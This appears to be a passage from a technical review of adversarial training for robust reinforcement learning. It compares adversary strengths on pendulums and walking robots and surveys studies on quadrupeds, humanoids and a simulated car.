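Zouitine and colleagues also tested each policy against the adversary it had trained with, and the order mostly reversed. On Hopper the NR-MDP scored 3140 and RARL 1040, and on HalfCheetah the NR-MDP scored 10,990 and RARL −74. They warn against ranking the methods by these scores, because the adversaries had different powers. The NR-MDP's scores are close to what Nie and colleagues' ordinary TD3 policies scored on the same two bodies with no attack, so its adversary was probably doing little harm.

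The suite's software could mislead anyone who wants to add the missing method. Its "ProbabilisticActionRobust" wrapper blends the two players' actions instead of letting the adversary take over at random. The published formula also uses α for the protagonist's share, so a user who copied α = 0.1 from Tessler and colleagues would give the adversary 90 per cent of every action.

Chen and colleagues' 2026 library, RobustRLlib, includes RARL but neither the PR-MDP nor the NR-MDP. Their results are still relevant to the choice because they tested each policy under several kinds of disturbance, which on Hopper included pushes on the torso, weakened motors, altered actions, delays and false observations. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that corrupts observations, was the best online method under altered actions. Domain randomization with SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed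 actions. Training against one kind of disturbance can therefore protect a policy against another, as the PR-MDP's result on the double pendulum also suggests. However, the ranking partly reflects resources, since ATLA-SA had about 5 million training steps and a memory of past observations, while RARL had 2 million steps and no such memory.

Two other suites provide less evidence on this question than their titles suggest. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tests only attacks on observations, against defences that filter the observations of an already trained policy. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) is more relevant because it can disturb observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. But Chen and colleagues count only four robust algorithms in its evaluation, and the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both Robust Gymnasium and RRLS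 as young and not yet widely used.

Most other experiments compare methods within one action space. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests RARL, a method that uses a group of adversaries, and a new method that learns a model of the dynamics, all with the forces Pinto and colleagues had used. After 1000 episodes, RARL and the group method both did poorly, and the new method had a clearly better worst case. As with CoDRA, the learning method made a large difference even though the adversary's powers stayed the same. Pan and colleagues' driving tests used only takeovers, and Nie and colleagues' attacks altered only actions.

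### How many newtons is an α of 0.1?

A fair comparison needs adversaries of equal strength, but a force limit is measured in newtons, while α is a share of the action or a probability of takeover. The single pendulum in the 2026 study shows how large the mismatch can be. Its motor accepts commands from −3 to 3 and multiplies them by 100, so it can push the cart with up to 300 newtons. At α = 0.1, the blending adversary contributes up to 30 newtons of this force, and the takeover adversary can use all 300 on one step in ten. The force adversary can apply up to 2.5 newtons, though it pushes the pole rather than the cart.

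One can compare these on a single scale by calculating how fast a pole that starts upright and at rest would be turning after one control step of 0.04 seconds. The figures below ignore friction and use the masses Zouitine and colleagues list for this task, 4.9 for the pole and 9.42 for the cart.

| Adversary | Largest force | Turning speed after one step | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 2.5 N on the pole | 2.6 degrees per second | Every step |
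| Blending | 30 N on the cart | 16 degrees per second | Every step |
| Takeover | 300 N on the cart | 160 degrees per second | One step in ten |

By this measure, the blending adversary was about six times as strong as the force adversary, and a single takeover was about sixty times as strong. This supports Tessler and colleagues' suggestion that α = 0.1 is too high for balancing a pole, and it may explain why both action-based methods did worse than ordinary DDPG when nothing disturbed the pendulum. An α of about 0.016 would have given the blending adversary the same turning effect as the force adversary.

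But even if the adversaries had equal turning effects, they wouldn't be equally hard to resist. The protagonist can cancel an expected disturbance at the motor, if the motor has enough spare power, but it can't cancel a push on the pole. A rule based on turning speed would also be useless for a walking robot, because the same push may be harmless or disastrous depending on which foot is on the ground.

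Another approach is to express every limit as a percentage. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, attacked the observations and actions of trained policies with limits of 25, 50, 100 and 200 per cent. Testing at several levels is an improvement because it shows whether a ranking depends on the strength chosen. But a 25 per cent change to a joint angle and a 25 per cent change to a motor command may not do equal harm, and it isn't obvious what 25 per cent of an outside force would mean.

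A designer could match the harm directly by training an adversary of each kind against the same frozen policy, then adjusting the limits until all three reduce its return by the same amount. The match would hold only for that policy and would weaken as the new protagonists learned. The designer could instead tune each method's limit with the procedure of Vinitsky and colleagues, which keeps some disturbances back for the final test, and allow every method the same number of trials. Lee and Lee did neither, so their results compare particular settings of the three adversaries and don't show the best each could do.

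## Are learned adversaries used to train real robots and vehicles?

At least two research groups have trained policies against learned adversaries and then run them on physical legged robots. Both groups started with policies that could already walk, and neither let the adversary take over control. Most of the other recent walking controllers described here were trained with random or scheduled pushes and loads instead. An adversary that disturbs a car's steering and acceleration was used only in simulation.

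### Four-legged robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for weaknesses in working policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, then trained the policies further to remove those weaknesses. The stronger of the two policies they tested came from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments.

The adversary could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, which imitates stumbling and slipping. It could also falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and alter the user's instructions about speed and direction. Each of these could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so a push took at least 0.2 seconds to reach full strength. Within these limits, no single kind of interference made the robot fall, but any two together did. An adversary that can only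 apply forces may therefore miss failures that occur only when a push and a sensor error happen at the same time.

A zero-sum adversary failed to topple the robot because the protagonist's reward included penalties for faults such as high torques and poor speed tracking, whereas a fall gave a reward of 0. If a struggling robot loses 0.1 per step, for example, the adversary gains 10 by keeping it struggling for 100 steps, but nothing by knocking it over. Shi and colleagues therefore penalised the adversary for every step on which the robot stayed up, and gave it smaller rewards for tilting or shaking the body and overloading the joints. In RACER, by contrast, the adversary loses reward when the robot comes close to falling. Shi and colleagues also penalised large network weights to make the disturbances smoother. Without this penalty, the adversary kept switching between extreme values, which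 real sensor errors rarely do.

The researchers couldn't reproduce the forces accurately outside the simulator, so they tested only false orientation readings and altered instructions on the physical robot. The results matched the simulation. Orientation errors of up to 3 degrees destabilised the robot, but errors of up to 2 degrees didn't. Such errors are realistic, since the robot's estimator was off by almost 3 degrees at worst on a flat indoor floor.

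Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary 5 per cent of the time. They kept this share low because frequent attacks can make a policy too cautious. New adversaries failed to topple the robot under the fine-tuned policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The physical robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had lost its balance under the original policy. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains. Because the fine-tuned policy was compared with the original policy, the results don't separate the adversary's effect from that of extra training.

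Another study of four-legged robots, Long and colleagues' 2024 work on H-infinity locomotion control, is closer to RARL. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a zero-sum game between a walking policy and a learned source of external disturbances, and reports that it made the robot more resistant to them.

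### A humanoid trained under selective attack

Zhang and colleagues' own study, first released as *Keep on Going*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. One policy walked over uneven ground with the help of a laser scanner, and another copied recorded human movements, including dances. The adversary could make the following changes:

- add errors to the robot's readings of its own body
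- stretch or shift the terrain map, for the walking policy only
- add to the protagonist's action, which is a set of target joint positions
- scale the two gains of the controller that turns those targets into torques
- scale the torques themselves.

The last three make this an action-perturbing adversary, and the first two also let it corrupt observations. It applies no outside forces, so it can imitate a weak motor but not every push to the trunk. Shi and colleagues had considered extreme joint-torque failures too rare in practice to be a realistic attack.

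At each step, the adversary also sets a switch b to 1 to attack or 0 to do nothing. Its reward is

R − λb,

where R increases when the robot falls, tilts or shakes, and λ is the price of an attack. The game is not zero-sum, because the adversary maximises its own expected return minus the protagonist's. In one example it left the robot alone on flat ground, then made a few changes as the robot was about to climb some stairs, and the robot fell.

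Zhang and colleagues argue that a protagonist can easily detect a constant attack and learns to be cautious all the time. To test this, they trained walking policies at four attack strengths, with and without the switch. In undisturbed conditions, policies trained under constant attack performed worse than those trained with domain randomization. With selective attacks, undisturbed performance fell more slowly as attack strength rose. The penalty for attacking, λ, still needed tuning. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the movement-copying policy, but raising it further to 10 made the policy worse because the adversary then attacked too rarely.

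The success rates in simulation were as follows.

| Test | Trained undisturbed | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned adversary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

The random disturbances and the adversary had the same limits and could change the same quantities. This makes the comparison fairer than the one on pendulums, where the random and adversarial forces differed in strength. But Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the 95.7 per cent was measured against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. If it wasn't, part of the result may come from the policy's familiarity with the attack.

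They then compared the last two kinds of policy on a physical G1, with 20 attempts on each terrain.

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all terrains, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and the randomly trained policy in 64. This difference is too large to be chance variation between attempts, but it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. In a 48-second dance, the randomly trained policy lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished.

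These results are the most direct evidence here that a learned adversary can improve a physical robot, but they don't show which of the adversary's powers caused the improvement. The randomly trained policy often tripped where two terrains met, on ridges too thin for the map to capture. Training with a false map could explain the improvement there just as well as training with altered actions.

### Humanoids trained without a learned adversary

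Some humanoid studies use "adversarial" for something other than an opponent. In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for a G1's legs and another for its arms. They call the arm movements adversarial because these disturb the robot's balance, but the arm policy is rewarded for following recorded human movements. The outside disturbances are random pushes, random forces on the hands and the pull of a virtual spring, which imitates a rope and grows stronger during training.

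*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversarial network to compare the robot's momentum and contact forces with examples of physically consistent walking. The protagonist earns more reward when the network can't distinguish the robot's values from the examples. The pushes follow a training schedule and don't come from a learned opponent.

In *HWC-Loco*, Lin, Qiao and colleagues (2025) state their goal as a max-min problem over a set of transition models, but they build the set from random disturbances. These include forces on every part of the body, strong sensor noise and sudden changes to the speed command. The robot has one policy for following commands, one for recovering its balance, and a third that switches between them.

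Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, give the policy an estimate of the disturbance while it is walking. A program calculates how the motors and gravity should change the robot's momentum, and attributes any other change to outside forces or errors in the model. If τ is this unexplained force or torque and τ̂ the estimate, then

dτ̂/dt = K(τ − τ̂).

On the physical robot, K was 3 per second. When a constant push begins, the estimate reaches 45 per cent of the push's true size after 0.2 seconds and 95 per cent after one second, and a further filter adds to the delay, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. The method therefore suits a load in the hand better than a quick shove. It changes the information the protagonist receives but leaves the choice of disturbances open, so a designer could combine it with a learned adversary.

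The table compares the training disturbances and the hardware results.

| Study | Disturbances in training | Largest force | Tests on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Random pushes and hand forces, plus a spring | Not stated | With 1 kg in one hand, an arm-tracking error of 0.16 radians, against 0.40 without the force training |
| Lee and colleagues | Scheduled pushes | Not stated | Recovery from pushes by hand, without measurements |
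| Lin and colleagues | Random forces and torques, redrawn once a second | 200 N and 200 N·m along each axis | Recovery from pushes, pulls and kicks, without success rates |
| Lyu and colleagues | Scheduled forces on the torso and hands | 40 N | Less sideways drift than without the estimate, with 1 to 4 kg in one hand and three trials per condition |

How hard a push is to withstand depends on both its force and its duration. In simulation, Dong and colleagues' G1 recovered from 250 newtons applied for 0.2 seconds, an impulse of 50 newton-seconds. Lee and colleagues instantly changed their simulated G1's speed by 3 metres per second, which takes an impulse of about 99 newton-seconds. Their policy kept the robot upright in 91.4 per cent of trials, compared with 73.4 per cent for the best alternative. People pushed the physical robots, so those pushes are hard to compare with these figures.

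Researchers also train four-legged robots with preset disturbances. *PA-LOCO* (2024) pushed the robot's trunk with horizontal forces of up to 60 newtons during training. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı used a schedule of disturbances from six directions in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026). Their controller survived 77.29 per cent of the time, averaged over a range of test disturbances in simulation, compared with 50.35 per cent for the conventional controller it built on.

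### Disturbing a car's steering and acceleration

RARARL's adversary takes sole control of a simulated racing car on some steps. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) instead uses an adversary that adds disturbances to a simulated car's commands. The car has to keep to its lane or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary can alter each command by up to 20 per cent of its maximum, which is 0.6 metres per second squared for acceleration and 4 degrees for steering.

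Ma and colleagues saw three problems with a zero-sum reward. Some protagonists became too cautious, and others failed so often early in training that they never recovered. The adversary also tended to use its full strength all the time, so the protagonist learned to resist only that pattern. They therefore gave the adversary the reward

−r + c,

where r is the protagonist's reward and c is a bonus for keeping disturbances small. The adversary earned 3 points if its change to the acceleration stayed below the limit, and another 3 if its change to the steering did.

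The adversary gets the same bonus for any disturbance below the limit. The bonus still discourages strong disturbances, because the adversary draws them from a Gaussian distribution. If the average is at the limit, about half the draws exceed it and lose the bonus, compared with about 2 per cent if the average is two standard deviations below. Early in training, weak disturbances should be enough to upset the protagonist, so the adversary can keep the bonus. Once the protagonist can resist them, the adversary should gain more from using stronger disturbances than it loses in bonuses.

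They tried both rewards with RARL and with neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. Self-play with the bonus did best. Its finished policy still had no collisions when a new adversary trained against it, while the policy trained without an adversary rapidly got worse.

The results were worse when the car's dynamics changed. In one test, the steering could turn by only 4.5 degrees per step of 0.05 seconds. In another, the distances between the axles and the centre of mass varied. Most of the adversarially trained policies did worse than the ordinarily trained policy in both reward and safety. Only self-play with the bonus improved safety, and it slightly lowered reward. The poor results in the steering test may be partly because the adversary could alter the steering by only 4 degrees. If the policy commands a change of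 20 degrees, the slow steering falls short by 15.5 degrees in the first step.

Ma and colleagues modeled the steering limit on a real test vehicle, whose wheels didn't follow commands exactly. They left testing the trained policy on that vehicle to future work.

### Rare failures or simple training?

Learned adversaries are good at finding failures that random tests miss. Shi and colleagues showed this in simulation, on flat ground, with the simpler of their two walking policies. Pushes on the robot's body could reach 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They tried constant random pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and short impacts. None of these toppled the robot in 1000 trials, but the learned adversary toppled it every time. Zero failures in 1000 trials means only that the failure rate under random pushes is probably below about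 0.3 per cent.

People did little better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three managed it. The best of them took 4.0 seconds on average, while an adversary also limited to five changes per second took 1.4 seconds.

A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood stronger attacks than one trained without pushes, but a learned adversary with the same force limit still toppled the robot. Fine-tuning the policy against the adversary further raised the force needed to topple the robot.

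Training against an adversary can also leave some of the robot's weaknesses unfixed. In one experiment, the adversary could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After fine-tuning against those pushes, the robot still fell to a new adversary that could push from both sides, and which mostly pushed in the direction the first one couldn't. Even when the adversary could push in any direction, each training run tended to settle on one form of attack.

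A failure that an adversary finds may also be very unlikely in use, because gusts of wind aren't timed to the robot's steps. The humanoid's results on slopes and gravel, which the adversary didn't choose, are therefore more persuasive than its resistance to the adversary.

Random disturbances are much simpler to use than learned adversaries. The designer has to set their range and timing, but doesn't have to train a second network or design a reward for it. Both groups that used adversaries on legged robots needed special rewards, a penalty to keep the disturbances smooth, and a way to limit the attacks. Without such measures, the adversary can make the policy worse, as it did in most of the car experiments. On the double pendulum, random forces also beat RARL in most tests.

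The humanoids trained with random or scheduled forces show that such training can produce policies that work on hardware. But none of the four studies compared its training disturbances with a learned adversary, so they don't show that random disturbances work as well. Lin and colleagues list as a limitation that their simulated disturbances may not cover the variety of real ones, and suggest that adversarial policies could improve the robot's ability to recover.
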